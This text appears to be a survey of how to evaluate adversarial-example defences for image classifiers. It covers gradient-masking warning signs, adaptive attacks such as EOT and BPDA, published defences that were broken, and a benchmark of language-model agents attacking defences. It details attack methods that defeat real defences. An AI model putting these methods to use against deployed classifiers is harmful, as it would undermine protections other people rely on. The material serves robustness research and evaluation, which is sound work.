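- **A one-step attack beats an iterative one.** An iterative attack can correct its course after each step, so it should do at least as well. If it does worse, it has probably become stuck at a point where the loss is higher than nearby but still too low to change the label.
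- **A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a result in the opposite order means that the white-box attack is making poor use of what it knows. Square Attack's lead over Auto-PGD on Xiao and colleagues' network is an example.
- **An attack with no limit on the perturbation sometimes fails.** With pixel values between 0 and 1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. A deterministic classifier must give all these pictures the same label, so its accuracy on ten equally common classes cannot exceed 10%. If accuracy stays higher than this, the attack is at fault.
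- **Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses.** Random changes are very inefficient, as the linear classifier showed. If 100,000 random points within the budget include an adversarial example and PGD finds none, the gradient is misleading the attack.
- **A larger budget doesn't increase the attack's success.** Every perturbation allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one, so true robust accuracy can only fall or stay the same. It should fall substantially when the budget grows a lot. *Busting the Paper Ballot* found that Auto-PGD's results on one network rose and fell as ε increased, which cannot reflect the network's true robustness.

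Each sign points to a flaw in the attack, but a better attack may not find many more adversarial examples. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* notes that the checks are also slow, and that black-box attacks in particular need a lot of computation and carefully chosen settings.

### Why passing all five is not enough

Athalye and colleagues warned that the signs might not cover every case of masking, but later researchers often treated the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that did so and gives a counterexample.

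Popovic and colleagues chose parametric noise injection (PNI), which adds random noise to a network's weights or layer outputs and learns how strong the noise should be. PNI's developers had found none of the five signs. Popovic's team adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks with and without PNI on 100 ImageNet classes, then attacked them with ten steps of PGD and five restarts. They ran the attack once with one noise draw per gradient and once with EOT over 25 draws. The table gives accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255.

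| Noise | Clean | FGSM | PGD, one draw | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.12% | 61.72% | 50.94% | not needed |
| Weights, one strength per layer | 82.02% | 71.24% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| Weights, one per channel | 82.54% | 72.68% | 60.38% | 42.62% |
| Weights, one per value | 79.76% | 72.42% | 63.40% | 48.00% |
| Layer outputs, one per layer | 82.08% | 67.32% | 55.12% | 42.64% |
| Layer outputs, one per channel | 81.92% | 67.90% | 55.92% | 43.34% |

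Every noisy network seems more robust than the network without noise when the attack uses one draw per gradient, but with EOT, which averages the gradient over draws, every one is less robust by 3 to 8 points. Averaging would not have changed the result for the network without noise, because its gradient is the same each time. The pattern held at 2/255 and on a vision transformer trained on all 1,000 classes. In all 16 comparisons, PGD with EOT left the noisy network less accurate than the original.

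The table also shows why the first warning sign fails to detect the problem. PGD beats FGSM on every noisy network, as it should. The noise makes the gradient less accurate but not useless, so PGD still improves with more steps, even though it overstates robust accuracy by 12 to 18 points. The signs are better at detecting gradients that have failed completely than gradients that have become less reliable.

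Popovic and colleagues don't explain why noise leaves the networks less robust than before. The noise may also have weakened the attack used in training, so that the networks learned from easier examples. The networks' higher clean accuracy fits this explanation.

Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT attacks to the checklist, but caution that this may still miss some cases. Papers continue to rely on such checks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) presents three of these expected behaviours, along with AutoAttack results, as evidence that its defence does not obfuscate gradients. *Auto-ART* concludes that no single procedure yet detects masking across deterministic systems, randomised systems and newer settings such as AI agents.

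Researchers can also test the gradient itself. *Keep It Real* (2025) studied defences that compress and rebuild an image before classification. For one of them, replacing its gradient with random noise barely changed the attack's success. The original gradient therefore contained almost no useful information for the attacker, and the defence's apparent robustness came from masking.

*DRIFT* (2025) checks whether the computed gradient matches the loss's actual behaviour. For a random direction v of length 1 and a small distance η, it compares

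vᵀ∇ₓL(x) with [L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv)] / 2η

On an ImageNet transformer, the typical mismatch was between 0.001 and 0.01, and the median length of the gradient was 1.67. A gradient of that length, spread over the 150,528 values of a standard image, has a typical slope of only about 0.004 along a random direction. An absolute mismatch of 0.001 to 0.01 would be comparable to the slope itself, so the mismatch is small only if *DRIFT* measures it relative to the slope.

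A close match can also occur on a masked network. When distillation rounds the loss to zero around an image, both sides of the comparison are zero. *DRIFT* also measures the gradient's length, which would reveal that case. But a gradient can have a normal length, match the loss locally and still lead PGD to a point where the loss stops rising before the label changes.

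## How to test a defence with an attack designed for it

A defence can withstand PGD, pass every gradient check and still fail against an attack that nobody has tried. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls robustness a negative goal because it requires that no attack within the threat model works, which no number of failed attacks can prove. Random testing is especially weak evidence, because a million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a billion trials.

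The failure of an existing attack is also weak evidence of robustness, because its designers tuned it on earlier defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) propose an informal theorem that, for any attack, someone can build a non-robust defence that stops it. The best evidence of robustness short of a proof is therefore the failure of an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the defence under test.

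### Building the attack

The advice in these two works comes down to six steps:

1. State the claim: the norm, the budget, the data, what the attacker knows and what counts as success.
2. Find the part that carries the defence, by reading the code and removing components one at a time.
3. Choose a loss that rises only when the attack gets closer to its goal.
4. Simplify the attack until it is as close to plain PGD as possible.
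5. Run it on the complete defence, from several random starts.
6. Add steps until accuracy stops falling, and go back to step 2 if anything looks odd.

An attack can refute a defence's claim only if it stays within the limits the claim sets. If developers claim robustness to ℓ2 perturbations of length 1.5, the attacker must stay within that length. The claim may also let the defender keep something secret, but only something that is easy to replace and that an attacker cannot work out from queries. The defender may hide random numbers drawn afresh for each image, but not a fixed vector that the system adds to every output, because an attacker can find that vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

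Complicated defences often depend on one component. Li and colleagues' generative classifier computes each class's score from four terms and ten random samples, and a detector then rejects unusual results. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of the four terms varied much between classes. PGD on that term alone reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. To fool the detector as well, they altered the image so that its internal features matched those of a clean image from another class, which succeeded every time on CIFAR-10.

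A loss can rise without bringing the attack any closer to success. Yin and colleagues' defence has a detector for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Their own attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the correct class scores 5 and two wrong classes score 3 and 1. A perturbation that adds 4 to every score raises this loss from 3 to 7 but leaves the answer unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class t in turn, and maximised

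h_t(x′) − max over i ≠ t of hᵢ(x′)

where hᵢ is the score for class i. This is positive exactly when class t wins. The attack then raises h_t further, so that the system doesn't reject the image for low confidence. Robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, with the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images.

The right loss may have no separate term for the wrong class's score. Roth and colleagues' detector adds noise to an image and rejects the image if the logits shift in an unusual way. It catches PGD's images because the classifier is too confident about them, and Carlini and Wagner's because they lie too close to the decision boundary. To make the logits look ordinary, Tramèr and colleagues minimised ‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖₂², where x_t is a clean image from another class. Roth and colleagues had claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks at 8/255. With one source of noise, the detector caught 17% of the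 new images, and none once the attack also averaged over the noise.

Simple attacks are easier to debug. Hu and colleagues' detector accepts an image only if noise barely changes the prediction and a gradient attack can quickly change the label. They tested it with an attack whose loss had four terms, which are hard to optimise together. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a high-confidence adversarial example with PGD, then ran a binary search along the line between it and the original image for a point that passed both checks. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector rejected none of the images.

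To check convergence, Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and confirming that the attack finds no more adversarial examples. This check can still mislead if the evaluator uses only one attack. Pang and colleagues tested an ensemble of varied networks with ten PGD steps at ε = 0.01 and reported 48% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 26% by tripling the step size, and then to 10% by using 250 steps, but adding more steps didn't reduce it further. Running the attack three times on each image lowered accuracy to 7%. They then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original, and repeating it a few times lowered accuracy to 0%.

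### Thirteen published defences

These five defences are among thirteen that Tramèr and colleagues examined, all accepted at leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all the developers had already tried adaptive attacks, unlike most developers a few years earlier. Tramèr and colleagues still got past every defence using known techniques, and twelve of the thirteen teams confirmed the results. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for six more of the defences, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 or 0.031 except where stated.

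| Defence | How it works | Earlier result | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | Keeps only the largest values in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | Trains each class's features towards a fixed point | 24% | under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines networks that each split the classes into two groups | 57% | under 5% |
| EMPIR | Takes a vote among networks with different numerical precision | 13.5% at ε = 0.1 | 1.5% at ε = 0.031 |
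| Mixup Inference | Blends the image with random others and averages the logits | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net | Drops random pixels and rebuilds the image | 50% | 32% |

The remaining two defences need different measures. One compresses MNIST digits. Its developers claimed over 75% accuracy with 55 altered pixels, although altering 25 can be enough to change which digit a person sees. An attack through the compression step had to alter a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network. The other defence detects attacks on speech recognition by comparing the transcript of part of a recording with the transcript of the whole. Evading it took a median change of 46 units on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 without the defence.

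The figures for k-Winners-Take-All, Mixup Inference and ME-Net come from versions that also used adversarial training, so they should be compared with adversarial training alone. Mixup Inference's base network had 42.5% accuracy without the defence, so almost all of the apparent gain disappeared. ME-Net's 32% is worse than the 40% or more that the same architecture reaches without ME-Net. The attack used in ME-Net's training was probably too weak to produce the worst perturbations.

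The original tests shared several faults. Some developers reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others ran several versions of iterative FGSM, which tend to fail together. Mixup's developers averaged the finished perturbations from several failed attacks, although averaging the gradients at each step would have given the attack a better direction. Hu and colleagues' PGD code left out the sign function, so the attack barely changed the image wherever the gradient was tiny. The error-correcting codes were reported to keep nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, which is impossible against a sound attack, yet their developers took the accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking.

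Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences for variety, so the failure of all thirteen isn't an estimate of the failure rate for defences in general. They also don't claim that the ideas are worthless. ME-Net's classifier was trained in the ordinary way on masked and rebuilt images, and when they attacked it without the preprocessing step, they could not get its accuracy below 10%.

### Scoring several attacks

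An evaluator who runs several attacks should combine the results image by image, as AutoAttack does. Suppose attack A leaves 60 of 100 images correctly classified and attack B leaves 55, but only 38 are classified correctly under both. An attacker can try both and use whichever works, so robust accuracy is 38%. The two totals alone would only place it between 15% and 55%.

For a share p measured on n images, the standard error is

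√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.38 × 0.62 / 100) ≈ 0.049

or about five percentage points. A test on 1,000 images would reduce it to 1.5 points. The standard error covers only the choice of images, not the error from weak attacks.

### Scoring randomised defences

If a defence draws random numbers, the same image may fool it on one submission and not on the next. Let q be the chance that an image fools one draw. If the attacker submits it k times and each draw is independent, the chance of at least one success is

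1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

With q = 0.3 and ten submissions, this is 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97. The table compares three ways of scoring the same image. The last column assumes that every wrong draw gives the same wrong class.

| Chance of fooling one draw | Success in one submission | At least one success in ten | Success against a vote of nine draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.001 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
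| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.9999 | 0.73 |

Single-draw scoring fits a system that classifies each image once and gives the attacker one attempt. Repeated-submission scoring fits an upload filter that lets people try again, because the attacker needs only one success. Majority-vote scoring fits only if the deployed system takes a vote with the same number of draws as the test. Scoring a single-draw system by a vote of nine credits it with protection that would require nine times as much computation.

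An attacker can defeat a randomised defence by submitting the same unmodified image repeatedly. Li and colleagues' classifier got unmodified test images wrong 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker who submitted one of them ten times would have a 40% to 65% chance of at least one misclassification. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) concludes that randomness is often unnecessary for robustness and recommends avoiding it where possible.

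For a defence that uses randomness, Carlini and colleagues suggest first attacking it with the random numbers held fixed. If the attack still fails, it probably has a fault unrelated to the randomness. Once the attack works, the evaluator can restore the randomness gradually and average over draws. The final score should come from new draws, because a perturbation chosen as the best of many attempts may have succeeded by chance.

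### Planting adversarial examples to test the attack

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, check whether an attack is strong enough by running it on a network that they know to be vulnerable. For each test image, their test works as follows:

1. Sample some points well inside the perturbation budget and others exactly at its edge.
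2. Pass all of them through the defended network, except for its last layer, and record the resulting features.
3. Train a new last layer to label the original image and the inner points 0, and the edge points 1. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on this two-class network, starting from the original image.

Every edge point is now an adversarial example, so a sound attack should find at least one. The new layer's logits cover the same range as the old layer's, because some weak attacks fail only when logits are very large or very small. Zimmermann and colleagues also run a random search with about as many queries as the attack. If the random search succeeds just as often, the test is too easy to show whether the attack is sound.

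A defence with a detector needs two tests. In the first, the attack must find a planted example that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector might pass this test if the detector rarely rejects anything, so in the second test the attack must find a planted example that the detector rejects.

The original evaluations of eleven of thirteen published defences failed the test. Later attacks had already broken nine of these eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. These stronger attacks passed the test. Failing the test discredits the evaluation but doesn't show that the defence is weak. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because real adversarial examples may be harder to find than planted ones.

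### What AutoAttack misses

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) applied this test to the original evaluation of a randomised defence, and the evaluation passed only 60% of the time. It had used AutoAttack, which left the defence with about 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10, whereas the adaptive attack by Zhang and colleagues left it with 11%.

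AutoAttack's rules rely on the same image always giving the same loss. If the loss varies randomly, Auto-PGD may shorten its steps unnecessarily and return to an image whose loss was high only by chance. Square Attack has the same problem when it compares two noisy scores.

AutoAttack's fixed settings can also fail against a deterministic defence. The network by Xiao and colleagues that kept 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack uses k-Winners-Take-All. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version to 0.16% by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each step, which smoothed out the jumps in the network's output. AutoAttack also cannot be applied directly to a system that rejects images, because its losses do not account for the detector.

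### Errors in the code

Mistakes in a few lines of code can make a defence look stronger than it is, just as a weak attack can. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) examined Sabre, a filter that Diallo and Patras placed in front of an adversarially trained classifier. Their paper, which a leading security conference had accepted, claimed that attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 succeeded only 11% of the time.

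Sabre's published figures already contained warning signs. It supposedly kept 92.66% accuracy at ε = 0.5, and on a set of speech recordings it scored higher under 20 steps of PGD (95.68%) than without an attack (83.57%). Carlini found a fault in the code, and the developers released three revisions in response. He broke each version by changing one line.

| Version | Fault | Change | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
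|---|---|---|---|
| Original | BPDA replaced a useful gradient with a poor one | Remove BPDA | 0% |
| First revision | A smoothed rounding step had a slope of the wrong sign | Add BPDA to that step | 0% |
| Second revision | Rounding to eight levels made the gradient zero | Skip the rounding while computing the attack | 0% |
| Third revision | PGD steps made the classifier more accurate | Reverse the steps | 4% |

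Carlini got the result for the first revision on a network he trained himself, because the developers had not yet released one. He doesn't explain why the gradients pointed the wrong way in the last version, and the developers did not check the images he sent them.

Diallo and Patras replied that a particular attack is not guaranteed to find the perturbations that must exist at ε = 0.5. That is true, but then the high accuracy reflects the attack's failure. They had also taken "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each image, and they considered gradient-free attacks outside their threat model. Carlini answered that an attacker who can compute gradients can also use attacks that don't need them.

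Attackers also make mistakes, and the first version of Zhang and colleagues' report overstated their success. Their attack ran in stages and measured each stage's budget from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, so after k stages a perturbation could be k times the permitted size. They now save the adversarial images to disk and check them with a separate script that loads the original data and the original defence. Such a script can measure each image's distance from the original and record the defence's label without relying on the attack's code.

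### Can language models do the work?

Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automated tool can replace an attack designed by hand. People still have to find the weak component and write a suitable loss, but the search for adversarial examples is already automatic. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that algorithms such as PGD, which need little computation, break these defences far more effectively than any human could.

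*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents could do this part as well. An agent receives a defence's code and a description, such as the paper that introduced it, and must produce images that fool the defence. The team searched more than 600,000 papers and selected 211 varied defences with public code. They got only 46 to run, mostly because the others relied on outdated software or lacked instructions. These 46 papers yielded 51 implementations, and the team added 24 simplified ones from a self-study course.

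An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real implementations. The agent that did best on the real implementations broke 21% of them and 54% of the exercises. In the conference version (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), a combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real implementations. Some published attacks on these defences may have been in the models' training data, but giving an agent the relevant attack paper barely improved its results. The benchmark may also contain simplified or poorly tuned versions of some defences, so breaking one of those versions doesn't show whether the original defence works.

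These results are an outdated measure of what agents can do, because the newest model in the project's public log, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. The closest later evidence is on attacks against language models. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents devised white-box attacks that beat more than 30 existing methods.

In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that weak evaluations have often slowed progress even on small image perturbations, and that language models pose problems that are less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate. A short program can decide whether an attack on an image classifier has succeeded by measuring the distance between the original and altered images and checking the classifier's label. Attacks on language models often can't be checked this way, because someone must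 first decide what counts as a harmful answer.

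## Defences that alter the image before classification

A preprocessing step in front of an existing classifier must remove a perturbation that may change each pixel value by only 3% of its range, while keeping the detail the classifier needs. Early defences of this kind apply a fixed or random transformation to every image. Later ones solve a small optimisation problem for each image, and a few adjust the network's internal features instead of the pixels.

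### Rounding, compression and quilting

Guo and colleagues tested five transformations on ImageNet in a paper accepted at ICLR 2018:

- Bit-depth reduction rounds each value to one of a few levels.
- JPEG compression converts blocks of pixels into frequencies and rounds those, most coarsely where they describe fine detail.
- Cropping and rescaling cuts out a random part of the image and enlarges it.
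- Total variation minimisation deletes random pixels and rebuilds the image from the rest, keeping the differences between neighbouring pixels small.
- Image quilting replaces small patches with patches from clean images and places the seams where they show least.

A linear classifier shows why rounding removes less than it seems to. Suppose g rounds to eight levels, which lie 1/7, or about 36.4/255, apart. A change of 8/255 disappears unless it carries a value past the midpoint between two levels. If the values are spread evenly, a push in one direction does this for 8/36.4, or 22%, of them. But each of those values then moves by a whole level, so the average shift is

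0.22 × 36.4/255 ≈ 8/255

With rounding, the score of the earlier classifier with 3,072 weights of size 0.01 shifts by about 0.96, the same as without it. Rounding does help if most values lie far from a midpoint between rounding levels, as in MNIST, where nearly every pixel is black or white.

In Guo and colleagues' tests, the best transformations kept more than 60% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried. They could not get a white-box attack to work, and they thought it crucial that the attacker could not see the random draws. Athalye and colleagues needed only the distribution of those draws. They attacked cropping with EOT, which averages gradients over random draws. They attacked bit-depth reduction and JPEG with BPDA, using the identity function as a smooth substitute for each transformation. Total variation minimisation and quilting are both random and non-differentiable, so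 Athalye and colleagues combined EOT and BPDA to attack them. Every targeted attack succeeded, and accuracy under the strongest transformation fell to 0% at the smallest budget Guo and colleagues had considered. Quilting may hold up better against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how it works, but that is weaker than white-box robustness.

### Random resizing and padding

Xie and colleagues' defence, from the same conference, relies on randomness alone. For a classifier that normally takes 299-by-299 images, it picks a side length r between 299 and 330, resizes the image to that length, and adds black borders to bring it up to 331 by 331. The picture can sit in (332 − r)² positions inside the border, so the number of possible patterns is

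33² + 32² + … + 2² = 12,528

Xie and colleagues tested three attacks: one on the undefended network, one on a single fixed pattern, and one on a small fixed set of patterns. The third was the strongest and left 32.8% accuracy on images the network had originally classified correctly. They dismissed an attack on a much larger set as computationally impossible.

An attacker can optimise over the whole distribution of patterns without covering them all at once. Athalye and colleagues did this with EOT after finding that the fixed-set attack had overfitted to its few patterns. Their attack reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten draws.

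### Thermometer encoding

Buckman and colleagues changed the form of the input. Their thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value x with l binary digits:

τ(x)_k = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of bits, one per level, and sets a bit to 1 if the value exceeds that level. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed adversarial examples to networks behaving almost linearly, and the encoding was meant to break that linearity. It also makes ordinary gradient descent on the pixels impossible, so Buckman and colleagues built an attack that works on the codes. On CIFAR-10, with each pixel changed by at most 0.031, the encoding kept 50% accuracy under this attack, and 80% when they also used the attack for adversarial training.

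One of their own results pointed to gradient masking. Examples made on an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced the 80% to 67%, so a transfer attack was beating the white-box one. Athalye and colleagues replaced each digit's jump with a ramp when computing gradients:

τ̂(x)_k = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

Without adversarial training, accuracy fell from 50% to 0%, and it was already 1% at half the budget. With adversarial training, it fell from 80% to 30%, whereas adversarial training without the encoding achieved roughly 50%. The encoding made the result worse because the network had learned to resist a weak attack.

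### Learned compression

Learned compressors use a neural network to encode and decode the image, and some replace lost detail with plausible detail. *Keep It Real* examines whether this realism makes them better defences. Realism here means that the rebuilt images are distributed like natural ones, even if a given leaf or hair differs from the original. One compressor, CRDR, has an adjustable realism setting, so the same compressor can be compared at different levels of realism.

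The table gives ImageNet accuracy for a ResNet-50 under ten-step attacks with a perturbation limit of 4/255. In the "unaware" column, the attacker runs PGD on the classifier alone. White-box PGD uses the true gradient through the compressor, or through a smoothed version of JPEG. The last two columns use BPDA with either the identity function or a U-Net trained to imitate the compressor.

| Compressor | Clean | Unaware | White-box PGD | BPDA, identity | BPDA, U-Net |
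|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.30% | 65.68% | 8.72% | 18.70% | 5.19% |
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 48.76% | 78.84% | 10.94% | 0.98% |
| HiFiC (realistic version of Hyperprior) | 61.53% | 59.52% | 11.83% | 44.65% | 24.04% |
| ELIC | 60.03% | 58.79% | 16.43% | 40.00% | 17.98% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 44.92% | 16.30% | 39.36% | 28.96% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 59.80% | 35.88% | 56.36% | 47.62% |

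Five of the six compressors look like excellent defences when the attacker is unaware of them, which shows how little such a test measures. Hyperprior's gradient proved no more useful than random noise, but the U-Net attack gets around that. High-realism CRDR does best under attacks that account for the compressor. Two more adaptive attacks changed little. One maximised the compressor's reconstruction error, and the other took gradients from a different realism setting, which lowered the 35.88% only to 34.50%.

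Ten attack steps are too few to give a final accuracy figure. On a sample of 5,000 images, high-realism CRDR had 36.10% accuracy after ten steps, 20.84% after 100 and 19.22% after 400. The low-realism setting fell from 16.24% to 7.68%. Realism still helps under the longer attack, and higher clean accuracy explains only part of the benefit, since the high-realism setting keeps 31% of its clean accuracy, compared with 17% for the low-realism setting.

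Three observations suggest that CRDR does not mask gradients: the true gradient is usually the best one for attacking it, accuracy falls almost to zero at large budgets, and the loss surface is no more jagged at high realism than at low. But the surface is far more jagged with either version of CRDR than for the classifier alone, with a standard deviation above 0.3 compared with 0.05. The study describes EOT as unnecessary because the compressors are deterministic. However, Tramèr and colleagues broke k-Winners-Take-All, which is also deterministic, by averaging gradients over nearby points to smooth a similarly jagged surface. The same technique might lower CRDR's accuracy below 19.22%.

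Even at face value, that figure is below what adversarial training achieves with the same architecture. *DISCO* (2022) lists an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with 64.02% clean accuracy and 34.96% under AutoAttack at 4/255. Compression also doesn't improve a network that is already robust. When *Keep It Real* placed CRDR in front of eleven leading RobustBench models, all eleven became less accurate.

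### DISCO

*DISCO* proposes a preprocessing network that predicts each pixel's clean value from features of the surrounding area. It reports that a ResNet-50 with this step keeps 68.2% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 72.64% on clean images. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, it reports 67.93% for a WideResNet-28-10 and 36.88% for the best adversarially trained network in its comparison.

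JPEG's score in the ImageNet comparison gives reason to doubt these numbers. A ResNet-50 with JPEG in front of it supposedly keeps 33.42% accuracy under AutoAttack. In *Keep It Real*, white-box PGD with 400 steps and the same budget reduced JPEG's accuracy to 0.26%. The JPEG settings may differ, but the clean accuracies are close, at 73.64% and 71.02%. The AutoAttack runs behind the comparison probably ignored the preprocessing step or got little useful gradient through it. If so, DISCO's figures have the same flaw, and its loss of only four points under attack is little evidence of robustness to an attacker who differentiates through it.

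### Noise and bilateral filters

A bilateral filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, giving the most weight to those that are close and similar in colour. This smooths flat areas and keeps edges. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) add Gaussian noise to the image and then apply a bilateral filter repeatedly. They do this in both training and testing, so the classifier has to be retrained, though not on adversarial examples.

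The argument for combining noise with a filter is that they help with different kinds of regions where the classifier goes wrong. Noise can knock an adversarial image out of such a region if the region is a thin filament, but not if it is a large ball. A filter pulls the image back towards natural pictures, which helps if the region lies far from them. The table gives CIFAR-10 results for a small network, with attack budgets of 0.03 in ℓ∞ and 0.51 in ℓ2. In the EOT column, the attack averages gradients over the noise.

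| Preprocessing | Clean | FGSM | Iterative ℓ∞ | EOT | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 3.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| Filter | 69.0% | 10.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 11.9% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 22.8% | 25.5% | 12.0% | 49.6% |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 33.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% | 58.5% |

Under most of the attacks, including EOT, the combination improves robustness by more than its components' separate gains added together. But FGSM does more damage than the iterative attack in both rows with noise, which is the first of the five warning signs of gradient masking. EOT halves the apparent robustness, so 18.9% is the better estimate. A better-tuned version kept 30.8% under EOT, its lowest result. The combination in the table kept 47.2% under the Carlini–Wagner attack.

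Stalder and colleagues also combine the preprocessor with adversarial training. They report a result that would rank third on RobustBench, although its standard rules exclude randomised models, and that took about 35% of the training computation of the previous best method. For a WideResNet-28-4, adding the preprocessor raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 58.28% to 67.24%, but accuracy fell to 62.36% under AutoAttack with EOT. The preprocessor therefore contributes about four points, less than half the nine-point gain measured without EOT.

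### Sharpening images before an attack

Liang and Pun (2026), in *Efficient Preemptive Robustification with Image Sharpening*, sharpen the image before the attacker receives it. This suits a sender worried about tampering on the way to the classifier. It does not protect against attackers who submit their own images, because they can skip the sharpening.

The method adds a scaled copy of the image's fine texture:

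xʳ = x + α · (K ∗ x)

Here K ∗ x applies a Laplacian filter, which multiplies each pixel value by eight and subtracts its eight neighbours. For a value of 0.6 whose neighbours are all 0.5, the filter gives 4.8 − 4.0 = 0.8, and at α = 0.15 the value rises by 0.12, to 0.72. This increase is about 31/255, three times the attack budget of 10/255 used in the main tests. The budget limits only the attacker's changes to the sharpened image, so the defender can change the image much more than the attacker can.

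Liang and Pun argue that classifiers rely heavily on texture, so stronger texture moves an image away from the decision boundary. They mostly tested transfer attacks, including targeted attacks and attacks made on ensembles of substitute models. Against one recent ten-step attack made on a ResNet-50, sharpening at α = 0.15 raised average accuracy across 17 other networks from 41.3% to 56.0%. Sharpening at α = 0.25 lowered average accuracy on clean images from 95.0% to 93.4% across 18 networks.

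They also report gains under ten-step white-box attacks, mainly at small perturbation budgets, but did not use AutoAttack. There is therefore good evidence that sharpening helps against transfer attacks, but little evidence that it helps against attackers with access to the network. Unlike the other defences here, sharpening doesn't interfere with the attacker's gradients, because the attack starts from the sharpened image. Longer white-box attacks would be an easy way to check how much of the gain is real.

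### Defences that optimise for each image

An adaptive test-time defence adjusts the image or the network for each input, usually by running gradient descent on a measure that needs no label. This gives it far more freedom than a fixed filter and also produces long computations that are hard to differentiate. Croce, Gowal and colleagues re-examined nine such defences in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022), giving the attacker full knowledge of the optimisation but not of the random draws.

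The table covers eight of the nine defences, all tested on CIFAR-10. The perturbation budget is 8/255, except for the layer-by-layer correction, which Croce and colleagues tested at 2/255 on a network they trained themselves. The "reported" figure for that defence comes from their reproduction of the original test. The "base" column gives results for the same classifier without the defence.

| Defence | What it does for each image | Reported | Re-measured | Base | Slowdown |
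|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Evolves the features towards stable points | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Hedge Defense | Raises the loss for all classes at once | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| AID-purifier | Lowers a detector's estimate that the image is adversarial | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Mao and colleagues | Makes features of transformed copies agree | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
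| Anti-adversary | Raises confidence in the predicted class | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Shi and colleagues | Makes predictions for altered copies agree | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Qian and colleagues | Takes one gradient step on a learned objective | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Chen and colleagues | Corrects the features layer by layer | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |

Four defences scored below the robust classifier they were meant to improve. SODEF's shortfall was only 17 images out of 1,000, so it is safest to conclude that SODEF, Hedge Defense and Mao and colleagues' method add nothing. AID-purifier's shortfall of 5.5 points is clearer. The ninth defence, which uses a generative model, produced the only large gain, from 0% to 33.7%, but its developers had claimed 69.71%.

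Some of the inflated figures arise because AutoAttack returns the original, unperturbed image when its attack fails. SODEF's developers ran AutoAttack on the base classifier and tested the defended one on the resulting images. The base classifier was already robust, so most of those images were clean. Croce and colleagues instead transferred the perturbations with the highest loss, whether or not they had fooled the base classifier. This lowered SODEF's measured accuracy from 60.9% to 52.2%, and from 66.8% to 58.2% in ℓ2, where the base classifier alone scored 59.1%.

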